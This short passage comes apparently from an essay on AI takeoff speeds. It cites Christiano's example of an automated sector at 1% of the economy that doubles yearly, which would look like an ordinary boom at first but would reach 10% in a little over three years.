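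Slow growth now would not rule out a rapid change later. In Christiano's example, an automated sector that made up 1% of the economy and doubled every year would add just one percentage point to growth, which could easily pass for an ordinary boom. The sector would reach 10% of the economy in a little over three years.
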